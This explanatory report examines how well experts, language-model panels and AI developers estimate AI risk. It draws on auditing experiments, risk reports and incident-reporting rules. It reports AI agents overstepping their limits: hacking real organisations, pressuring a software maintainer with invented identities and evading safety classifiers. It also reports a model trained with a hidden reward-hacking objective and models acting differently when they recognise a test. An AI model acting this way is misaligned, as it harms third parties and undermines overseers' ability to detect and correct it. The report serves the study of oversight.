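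Murray and colleagues also compared human estimates with those of language models, but they acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong. They hope to publish predictions about future uplift studies before the results are known. Data from security companies might also help. One of the researchers' models predicts a large rise in a form of ransomware attack once AI models master a test called BountyBench, and they think the rise would be large enough for these companies to notice. Attributing the rise to AI would be harder, because AI models and criminals' methods are changing at the same time.

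### A Delphi study of 272 experts

The Delphi method can collect many more opinions, but a large panel may still be poorly calibrated. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they felt qualified to judge, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophe, included outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. After each of the first two rounds, they saw the group's answers and reasons and could revise their own.

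On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments continued as they were. The highest figure was 21.5% (95% interval: 16.9% to 26.4%), for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. The interval describes how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts. It would not contain the true risk if such experts were all wrong in the same direction.

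Saeri and colleagues did not test their experts on questions with known answers. They caution that their panelists are specialists without a forecasting record, that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that the figures represent beliefs rather than "calibrated real-world frequencies". The answer format may also have affected the figures, because someone with no idea how to divide 100 points among five levels of harm might give each level 20 and so appear to believe in a 20% chance of catastrophe. The organisers could check for this by asking the same experts to divide points among levels of harm for a past year with known losses.

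The five-year horizon makes these estimates easier to check than forecasts for 2100, but the experts were not asked for the chance that at least one of the risks would cause a catastrophe. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, that chance would be 85%, and five years without a catastrophe would be strong evidence against the panel's estimates. If the risks mostly occurred together, the chance might be little higher than 21.5%, and five years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence. The experts probably believe something in between, because many of the risks have common causes.

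### Language models as panelists

Language models can answer hundreds of seed questions, which would tire a person, so they are much easier to test. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave a single language model five expert roles, such as malware analyst and compliance officer. In the full method, the five simulated experts make separate estimates, read an anonymous summary of the group's arguments and revise their answers.

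The researchers tested the panels against known answers, using published results from three sets of cybersecurity problems. They hid one AI agent's success rate, showed the panel the remaining results, and asked for the missing figure. They used only the first round of estimates. The table shows the average error in percentage points for panels built on two models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, and for the simple rule of predicting the average of the other agents' results.

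| Test | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Average of the other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

The panels did much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test. Lorenz and Fritz did not ask for ranges with a fixed level of confidence, so there is no exact target, but ranges that miss the true value in most cases, as they did in the lowest-scoring test, are too narrow to be called plausible.

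The panels also depended on recognising the AI agents by name. Without the names of the agents or the tests, the panels' estimates on Cybench and CyberGym were no better than noise. Using knowledge of a product is legitimate, but it may help less with a new kind of model. On CyberGym, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had been shown. A safety assessor judging the most capable model yet would face the same problem.

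Lorenz and Fritz also compared the language-model panels with human experts. In a study of malware development, two human panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel was within 5 points of one of them, but neither human panel's answers could be checked, so this shows agreement rather than accuracy. They also compared the models with experts from a study of melting ice sheets that had followed Cooke's method. For 2050 under strong warming, the models' median estimates of sea-level rise were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' 120.

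Five simulated experts are much less independent than five people. In a study of ransomware, answers from different roles played by the same model differed by only 2.4 points in the first round, and by 0.5 points in the second, after the group's arguments had been shared. Answers from different models playing the same role differed by more than 4 points in both rounds. Someone who looked only at one model's final answers might mistake their near-unanimity for certainty. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the first round and at disagreement between models instead.

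### The missing check against real outcomes

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes calibrating language models against ground truth as "a key unresolved challenge". It adds that human experts are an uncertain standard of comparison because groups of them disagree so much. It also identifies a danger of circularity when AI systems estimate the risks of AI systems. A model with a systematic blind spot might overlook the same danger both in its own behaviour and in its estimate of the risk.

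The paper finds the same problem in risk models generally. Nobody can show that a model of catastrophes is accurate without comparing it with outcomes, but the model is meant to help prevent those outcomes. Workshop participants did not find a way round this. They suggested checking whether a model's conclusions hold when its inputs are changed within reason, which would reveal fragile estimates but not ones that are consistently wrong.

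Jackson and colleagues also recommend testing parts of a risk model by comparing its estimates with the results of uplift studies before adding those results to the model. If a model had used forecasters' median estimate of how many novices with AI would complete the laboratory tasks, the trial would have shown that this input was about five times too high. The trial would not have tested the model's estimate of how many people would attempt an attack.

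## Can evaluation results stand in for incidents?

A developer may go years without learning of a serious incident, but it tests its models constantly. If assessors recorded a forecast before each test, they could check its accuracy within days. The record would show how well calibrated each assessor is about test results. Whether it is also evidence of their calibration about real harm depends on how closely the tests resemble real use.

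### Sealing a forecast before a test

A procedure for this could have six steps:

1. The organisers fix the test. They specify the model version, its tools and time limit, the number of attempts and what counts as success.
2. Each assessor privately gives a probability or a range for every result, and says what she would recommend if the result turned out high or low.
3. The organisers seal the forecasts, for example by leaving them with an outside body. They can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that would no longer match if anyone altered it. The file should contain some random text, or an outsider could recover a simple forecast by computing the code for every possible answer.
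4. People who have not seen the forecasts run the test.
5. The organisers score the forecasts with a proper scoring rule and compare them with a simple alternative, such as predicting the previous model's result.
6. They publish every forecast, including the misses.

The last step matters because a team can look calibrated by withholding some of the forecasts it got wrong. Suppose a team gives each of 20 results an 80% chance and 12 of them happen. The team is overconfident, since only 60% came true. But if it publishes the 12 successes and only three of the eight misses, 80% of the published forecasts will have come true. If the organisers had announced the number of sealed forecasts at the start, readers would know that five were missing.

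Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 sets levels of "notable capability" for its biology tests. These levels show which results Anthropic considers important, but not how likely it thought they were. On the virology test, the level was the human experts' average of 22.1%. Opus 5 scored 59%, but the earlier Opus 4.8 had scored 47%, so Opus 5's pass was unsurprising.

The same card gives an idea of how quickly outcomes could accumulate, since it compares Opus 5 with the older Opus 4.7 on five automated research tasks. Opus 5 did better on four and worse on the fifth, time-series forecasting. An assessor who had given each improvement a 90% chance would have a Brier score of 0.17, slightly worse than the 0.16 for an assessor who had said 80%.

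Five evaluation results are too few to show whether an expert is overconfident. Even 40 results from one model would not be enough, because they would not be independent, so she would need to make forecasts for many releases. Anthropic published system cards for three releases in the two months from late July 2026, so she might have a useful record within a few years.

In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models for dangerous capabilities in persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation and self-reasoning, and found no strong ones. They also made an early attempt to forecast such results by commissioning professional forecasters to predict when AI models would do well on these tests. The median dates ranged from 2025 to 2029, depending on the capability.

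The accuracy of those forecasts is still unclear because most of the dates have not passed, and scoring them now would introduce the early-resolution bias that Lehmann found on Metaculus. The tests are also old. Gemini 1.0 is several generations old, and in 2025 Phuong and colleagues published new tests of stealth and situational awareness. If developers stop running an old test, forecasts about it may never be resolved. Forecasting the next model's score, instead of the year some model will reach a given score, would avoid most of these problems.

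### What planted answers revealed about fingerprint examiners

Some experts judge cases whose true answers nobody ever learns. A fingerprint examiner who matches a crime-scene print to a suspect rarely finds out for certain whether she was right. The FBI learned that it had misidentified a print from the 2004 Madrid bombing, but an examiner can't learn her error rate from a few famous mistakes.

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, measured error rates using prints whose sources they knew. The researchers, from the FBI and the research organisation Noblis, gave 169 practising examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744. Both prints came from the same finger in 520 pairs and from different fingers in the other 224. The researchers made the different-finger pairs hard by searching a database of more than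 58 million people for prints that looked alike.

| Error | How often | Examiners who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching prints from different fingers | 6 of 4,083 comparisons (0.1%) | 5 of 169 |
| Ruling out a match between prints from the same finger | 7.5% of comparisons | 85% |

The examiners were much more careful to avoid false matches than to avoid missing real ones, which fits a profession that regards false matches as the more serious error. When they did declare a false match, they often did not realize that their judgement was uncertain, and they described only two of the six comparisons as difficult.

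No two examiners made the same false match, so an independent second opinion would probably have caught all six. A study by the Miami-Dade police also suggests that independent review catches false matches. According to NIJ's *Evaluative Research*, examiners there made no false matches and missed 3% of real ones when independent reviewers checked their decisions. Second opinions are less likely to catch errors that examiners share. One pair in the FBI study included a badly distorted print. Of the 18 examiners who saw it, 15 wrongly ruled out a match and none correctly declared one.

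Test results for one task may not carry over even to a similar one. *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* describes a later study of palm prints with 226 participants. The false-match rate was 0.7%, several times the rate for fingerprints, and the missed-match rate was 9.5%.

The fingerprint examiners could also decline to answer, and in 23% of their decisions they judged the crime-scene print unusable and made no comparison. Researchers disagree about how to treat such answers. *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* describes a 2019 proposal by Dror and Langenburg to remove the "inconclusive" option where there is enough information to decide, because it lets examiners avoid hard decisions. Safety assessors can similarly avoid a judgement by writing that they cannot rule something out. If the organisers ask for a probability instead,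 an unsure assessor can answer 50% and still be scored.

The examiners knew they were being tested, and most had volunteered. Ulery and colleagues would ideally have slipped the test prints into ordinary casework, but thought this might be infeasible for agencies that handle physical evidence. Slipping simulated incidents into an AI developer's logs would be easier because the logs are already electronic.

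### Hiding a flaw in an AI model

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested auditors in a similar way. They trained a language model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting errors in reward models, the automated systems that score a model's answers during training. The researchers invented many of these errors. For example, they taught the model that reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, and the model began adding chocolate where it did not belong.

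Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Those three could examine the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages and read the replies. This suggests that access matters a good deal, though the fourth team may also have been unlucky or less skilled.

Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%. The exercise also involved only one altered model and no normal ones, so it could not measure how often auditors raise false alarms. That rate becomes important when real flaws are rare. Suppose auditors detect 75% of flawed models and wrongly flag 5% of sound ones. If half the models are flawed, as they might be in a test, about 94% of the flagged models are actually flawed, compared with only 13% if one model in 100 is flawed.

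A larger exercise could mix altered and normal models and ask each auditor for the probability that a given model has a hidden objective. The organisers would know the answers, so they could score each auditor's calibration as well as their success rate.

It is harder to know whether planted flaws resemble real ones. Ulery and colleagues could use real fingerprints and ask the examiners whether the prints were typical of casework, and a large majority of those who replied said they were. Nobody has a collection of real hidden objectives to sample from. Marks and colleagues installed theirs partly by training the model on documents that described the reward models' errors, so a team with the training data could search for those documents. An objective that arose by accident might leave no such evidence in the data. It might also be cruder and easier to spot, so it is unclear whether the exercise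 overestimates or underestimates what auditors can do. But organisers can only plant flaws they have thought of, and a good score on those is weak evidence that auditors would find others.

### From a small test to a large deployment

Even a realistic test may be too small to reveal rare failures. Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but people may send it billions after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in the test.

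Jones and colleagues' method gets more information from each query than an ordinary test, which records only whether the model gave a harmful answer. A model can answer the same query in many ways, so a query that produced a refusal may still have had a one in 10,000 chance of producing something dangerous. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, and estimate it by asking the same question many times or, for a specific answer, by computing the probability directly from the model. Rather like a near miss, it shows how close the model came to failing.

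Most of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few worst queries. Extreme value theory, which statisticians also use to estimate the size of rare floods, deals with values of this kind. Under fairly general conditions, the extremes of a large sample follow one of three patterns, even if little is known about the other values. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel pattern, for the following score, where p is a query's elicitation probability:

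score = −ln(−ln p)

The score is higher for more dangerous queries. If the assumption holds, the worst score among n queries is roughly:

(ln n − d) / c

The constants c and d come from a straight line fitted to the ten highest scores in the test. For the original probabilities p, this means −ln p shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in queries.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the worst has a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in a typical batch of 100 has a 0.0001% chance. Between the smaller number and the larger, −ln p fell by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Reducing it by another third at each step gives the forecasts:

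| Number of queries | Worst query's chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.5% |

If every query follows the same pattern and the model answers each once, the test has about a 0.1% chance of producing at least one harmful answer, while a deployment of 100,000 queries has about a 12% chance.

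The forecasts are sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test. If the worst of the 1,000 queries had carried a 0.003% chance instead of 0.01%, the same calculation would give 0.27% for 100,000 queries, about a sixth of the original forecast. Fitting the line to ten queries instead of two reduces this problem but does not remove it.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on Claude models from 2024, using queries for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They compared it with a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the queries instead of concentrating on the worst. The table converts their average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors.

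| Forecast | Average error, Gumbel method | Average error, log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful answer to the worst query | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a set level of danger (from 1,000 test queries) | Factor of 6 | Factor of 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 test queries) | Factor of 20 | Factor of 320 |

For the worst query, 72% of the Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The share was 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was still a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of these errors probably concerned tiny probabilities, because the average absolute errors were all below two percentage points.

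The method underestimated the worst query's danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. It therefore tends to overestimate the danger, which is preferable in a safety test but is still a bias. In a separate experiment, the overestimates grew as the forecasts extended further beyond the test.

In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword. They also tried the method on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being switched off, and it again generally outperformed the log-normal method. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's choice between two written options may not reflect what it would do in a more open-ended situation.

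The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests, while a real one could easily be a million times as large. The method also assumes that people will send the same kinds of query after release as in the test, but someone trying to misuse a model will change tactics when the first attempts fail.

Developers can check some of these extrapolations after release. When Anthropic monitored the use of Opus 5 inside the company, it found attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, or more rarely to gain improper access to a service, in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions. A safety team could forecast this rate before each model goes into use and score the forecast a few weeks later. The measured rate would still depend on what the monitoring detects, but it comes from real work, so it is closer to incident data than a test result is.

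### Risk ratings that cannot be scored

Developers combine test results and other evidence into an overall judgement of risk, which they often state in words. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe.

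Anthropic still called the risk from misalignment very low in both of these system cards the following summer, even though it thought the risk had risen. The June 2026 *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the risk higher than for previous Sonnet models, and the July card for Opus 5 rated it higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview.

In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its risk rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, attributes the change to increased uncertainty after those incidents came to light. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low".

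The July card defines the outcome it rates as "significantly harmful outcomes that are substantially enabled by misaligned actions". Its discussion of this risk does not specify what probability counts as very low, or over what period. The summaries of the September cards refer instead to "catastrophic harm". This may only be looser wording, but "catastrophic harm" is narrower than "significantly harmful outcomes", so the two ratings may not cover quite the same outcomes.

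Without a probability, nobody can calculate a Brier score. One reader may take "low" to mean a 0.1% chance of catastrophe a year, and another may take it to mean 5%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 99% under the first reading and 60% under the second, so such a decade would be little evidence against either. If a catastrophe did happen, the company could fairly reply that low does not mean zero. A move from "very low" to "low" could mean that the risk doubled or that it rose a hundredfold.

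The ratings do carry some information. A regulator can learn the direction of change from Anthropic's statement that a new model is riskier than older ones, and later evidence could show that the statement was wrong. Even a broad range, such as 0.1% to 1% a year, would let outsiders check whether the company's estimates were consistent with one another and with the incident record.

Vague words also make it hard to follow the argument behind a rating. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely". It supports this claim with four lines of evidence, two suggesting that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely".

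Suppose each of the two "unlikely" lines of evidence would, on its own, move an undecided reader from 50% to 20%, and each of the two "somewhat unlikely" ones from 50% to 35%. If all four are independent, together they bring the reader down to about 2%. If they all rest on the same observations, the reader should stay near 20%. The second figure is about ten times the first, but in conversation either might be called "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

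The timing of the change suggests that test results can't fully replace incidents. Anthropic published the Opus 5 card on 24 July, and by that day its review had identified three cases of models breaking into other organisations' systems. The card described Opus 5 as the company's most aligned model so far on its automated behavioural audit. Within weeks, Anthropic raised the rating to "low", citing the incidents rather than a worse audit result. Opus 5.5 then did better on the audit than any earlier model, but the rating stayed at "low".

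### Where test results mislead

One reason for caution is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. The Opus 5 card reports elevated levels of this awareness, though lower than in some other recent models. Anthropic tries to reduce the problem by using real software and material from real working sessions. It considers it unlikely that awareness significantly undermined its conclusions, but "unlikely" is another verbal probability, about something the company can't easily observe.

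A model's ability to recognise tests could greatly weaken the evidence from evaluations. If a model recognises 800 of 1,000 tests and behaves well whenever it does, a clean record provides only as much evidence as 200 tests. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is then 1.5% instead of 0.3%. Fingerprint examiners may also take more care when they know someone is checking, but Ulery and colleagues could at least ask them to work as they normally would.

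Tests also become less informative as models improve. Anthropic used to rely on a set of automated research tasks to show that its models could not dangerously speed up AI research. Opus 5 passed the thresholds, which were based on top human performance, on all but two tasks, so the company no longer treats the set as evidence either way. It also dropped one cybersecurity test because the best models were getting nearly full marks. If every new model passes a test, its results are easy to forecast, and including them would give an assessor an undeservedly good score.

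When the research tasks stopped being useful, Anthropic relied on judgement. Its main stated reason for thinking that Opus 5 was below the threshold for automating AI research was that its staff had used the model every day and it did not seem close to replacing them. They are probably in a good position to know, but people have misjudged how much AI helps them before, as the trial with software developers showed. The company could test its staff's impressions by asking them to predict which tasks the model would complete without help.

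Judgement also determines which tests a company runs. Because Anthropic believed that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than its strongest models, it used only automated tests for biological risks and did no expert red-teaming or trials with human participants. This saves effort where a surprise is unlikely. But if the belief were wrong, the company would have skipped some of the tests most likely to reveal the mistake.

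Models with high scores do not always do useful work either. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated biology tests, and slightly better on some. Anthropic also had the models plan a 24-hour, $10,000 project to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. An early version of Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs in one of its two attempts and nothing in the other, after getting stuck checking its own work.

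Anthropic cited these attempts among its reasons for judging that Opus 5 was less able than Mythos 5 to help develop new biological weapons. That judgement may well be right, but three attempts are weak evidence against a group of standard tests. Outsiders could trust the conclusion more if the staff had sealed their forecasts and said beforehand how much weight the protein project should carry. Otherwise, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the staff would have given the project as much weight if Opus 5 had done well.

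Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic's decision about AI research relied partly on internal measures of how much its models speed up its own work, and it releases little of this information "for competitive reasons". Outside reviewers can help only as far as their access allows. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, is based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they did not change their conclusions. Readers can be fairly confident in that account, but would not normally hear of a review that a company had vetoed.

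Better tests partly depend on better knowledge of incidents. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that it has extended its alignment tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and "scenarios modeled on real incidents", and that the testing still has limits. A developer can build such a scenario only if it knows what happened, and it will know little about a competitor's incident unless the competitor describes it in detail.

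## What would incident reports have to contain to improve calibration?

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published an unusually informative *Incident Report*. AISI had set AI agents a hacking challenge on simulated networks and run it 122 times with seven models. The report describes 10 runs in which an agent went beyond the task and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused to approve the code.

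Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, with a 95% interval of 4% to 15% if the runs were independent. AISI gave enough detail to separate the two models involved from the other five.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
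| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4% to 15% |

The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found the messages and followed them. If one Mythos 5 run prompted the other eight, excluding those eight leaves one run in 35, or about 3%, in which an agent started such activity unaided.

The 8% also probably overstates the risk to ordinary customers considerably, because of the test conditions. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous hacking. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake.

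AISI could not tell how far the agents thought the situation was fictional. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic later found that Mythos 5 was very hard to turn away from the attack, even after the company told it the developers were real. A mistaken belief that nothing was real therefore probably does not fully explain the attack.

### What the ten cases would show on their own

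If AISI had described only the ten bad runs, readers could not have calculated a rate and would have scored forecasts wrongly. The table gives the Brier scores (lower is better) of four assessors who each state the same probability of unsanctioned action for every run.

| Forecast for each run | Score from all 122 runs | Score from the 10 cases alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.080 | 0.980 |
| 8% | 0.075 | 0.846 |
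| 30% | 0.123 | 0.490 |
| 100% | 0.918 | 0 |

The assessor who expects disaster every time gets a perfect score on the ten cases alone, but comes last by a wide margin when all 122 runs are scored.

A forecast also needs to specify what counts as one incident. AISI catalogued 19 separate actions in the ten runs, most of which belonged to one line of activity. Different readers could count this as 19 incidents, ten or one.

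### The information an analyst needs

An incident count is hard to interpret without the exposure, meaning the amount of activity in which an incident could have happened. Suppose a developer has ten incidents in 1,000 one-hour runs one year and ten in 500 four-hour runs the next. The risk per run has doubled while the risk per hour has halved. Reporting both runs and hours would show this, and for public products the developer could report the numbers of users and conversations. It should also break the figures down by model and by safeguards, because rates can differ widely within an overall figure such as AISI's 8%.

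Near misses provide more data when serious incidents are rare, as nuclear regulators found with accident precursors, but developers have to count the same things. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US standards agency NIST and two security agencies, gives official definitions. In a "control incident", an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. A near miss is an event that fell short of this but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of it. Two developers could read that phrase very differently, so each should publish its rule for identifying near misses along with its count.

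NIST's definition leaves out actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. This helps researchers study what agents do unprompted, but it leaves some of the harm uncounted. It is also unclear how the definition applies to AISI's later agents, which followed instructions left by an earlier one. If the earlier agent counts as an "adversarial source", fewer than ten of the 122 runs contained a control incident.

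Developers should also explain how they found each incident and where else they looked. AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. AISI then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scanning and expert reading. If it had investigated only the run that set off the alarm, it might have reported one case instead of ten.

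Two independent searches of the same runs can be used to estimate how many incidents both missed. Suppose monitoring finds 12 incidents and a later review finds 10, six of which monitoring had also found. The review caught half of the 12 incidents that monitoring found. If it also caught half of all the incidents, there were 20 in total. The two searches together found 16, so both missed four. The true number is probably higher, because obvious incidents are easier for both searches to find.

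Incident reports would have to give the date each incident happened and the date it was discovered, so that analysts can adjust recent counts for incidents not yet discovered. If developers usually find 40% of incidents within a month, four known incidents from last month suggest a true total of about ten. Analysts would estimate the 40% from the dates of older incidents, and it will change if monitoring improves.

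The developer's earlier risk estimate would show whether an incident was a surprise. AISI said that the agents' actions were "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate", which suggests that it had underestimated the risk but doesn't show by how much. If it had forecast a 1% chance for each run, the chance of ten or more bad runs would have been less than one in a million, assuming the runs were independent. If it had forecast 5%, the chance would have been about 9%, so that many bad runs would not be strong evidence of a mistake. A fair comparison requires a dated estimate that defines the outcome precisely.

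Finally, developers should report when they have found no incidents. Without such a report, readers can't tell whether nothing happened, nobody looked or the company withheld what it found. A developer could state, for example, that it had reviewed 10,000 runs and found no incidents, using monitoring that caught half of the simulated incidents its staff had planted. That would put a 95% upper bound of about 0.06% on the risk per run, if the runs were independent and real incidents were as easy to detect as the planted ones.

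### What the current rules require

The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce this since August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems but kept the reporting duty. A voluntary Code of Practice adds details and deadlines. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law follow in January 2027. The US federal arrangements began in October 2026 and are still changing.

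| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine publication |
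| California, SB 53 | Injury or death after theft of a model or loss of control over it, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised totals once a year from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | An annual report |
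| US federal arrangements | Any incident involving a company's models, according to a White House task force; control incidents and near misses, under NIST's voluntary practices | "Immediately", according to the task force | The task force, NIST and the National Security Agency | No fixed requirement |

The next table compares the contents of the reports with AISI's. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the federal practices.

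| Information | AISI's report | EU Code of Practice | California and New York | Federal practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Number of runs | Not required | Not required | Not listed |
| Near misses | Described but not counted | Only if linked to a serious incident | Not required | Yes, voluntarily |
| How the developer found the incident | Yes | No separate item | Not required | Not listed |
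| Dates | Event and discovery | Start and end of the event | Event only | Timelines for affected parties |
| Earlier risk estimate | No number | In a separate report on the model, possibly in words | Not in the incident report, though California collects summaries of risks from internal use | Developers assess risks before starting a run |
| No incident | 112 clean runs | Not required | Not required | Not listed |

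None of these rules requires exposure data or reports of periods without incidents. An official who had every report could therefore count incidents but not calculate how often they happen. The rules seem designed mainly to alert officials to emergencies and help them respond, which doesn't require knowing the rate.

### Incidents below the threshold

Few incidents have to be reported under the state laws. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara of the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that California officials considered the attack on Hugging Face below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Fischer and Presta conclude that no such breakout has clearly met the definition that California, New York and Illinois share.

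California's first annual report could therefore show no incidents for a year in which agents from at least three developers broke into other organisations' systems. A forecaster who answered zero to "How many critical safety incidents will California count in 2026?" might get a perfect score without knowing anything about how AI models behave. A high threshold is defensible, since an emergency office has little use for hundreds of minor reports, but developers could describe serious incidents in full and give only a count of the rest.

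European reporting rules are less clear. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, although it arguably did not meet the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. According to Fischer and Presta, the Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The European Commission has said in non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches.

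GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, rules on which data developers must keep, protection for those who report early, and follow-up to make sure developers fix what went wrong and share the lessons.

Another recommendation is to attribute agents to their developers more reliably. This matters for calibration because an incident that nobody can attribute is missing from every developer's count. In September the research group Transluce reported that AI agents had tried and failed to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada in May and June. The attempts resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but Transluce could not confidently link them to the company.

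GovAI's seven recommendations would make the record of incidents much more complete, but they do not include exposure, earlier risk estimates or reports of no incident. GovAI aims to learn why systems fail, and a good investigation can do that without an incident rate, but an assessor testing a 1% forecast needs the rate as well.

### Are federal reports compulsory?

The US government's position on incident reporting is confusing. In October 2026 President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials. On 9 October, after Anthropic told the task force that one of its models had submitted visa applications to the State Department, the task force's leaders declared that reporting was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) points out that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce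 this or what the penalties would be.

A week later, NIST called its own practices voluntary. Task force head Jay Clayton discussed incident reporting in an interview on 17 October, and MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the group was still considering mandatory requirements. No federal law or regulation requires AI developers to report safety incidents, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, and bills that would require it have stalled in Congress. The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September does not require them to notify regulators either.

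The government has not yet decided what a federal incident report must contain. According to Hoefer, the task force gave Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, the job of designing the reporting process. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has 120 days from its first official meeting on 15 October to settle how the government should handle AI, and that the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. In November, Michael described progress on national reporting standards, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Adding exposure to the form would be much easier now, before companies start using it, than later.

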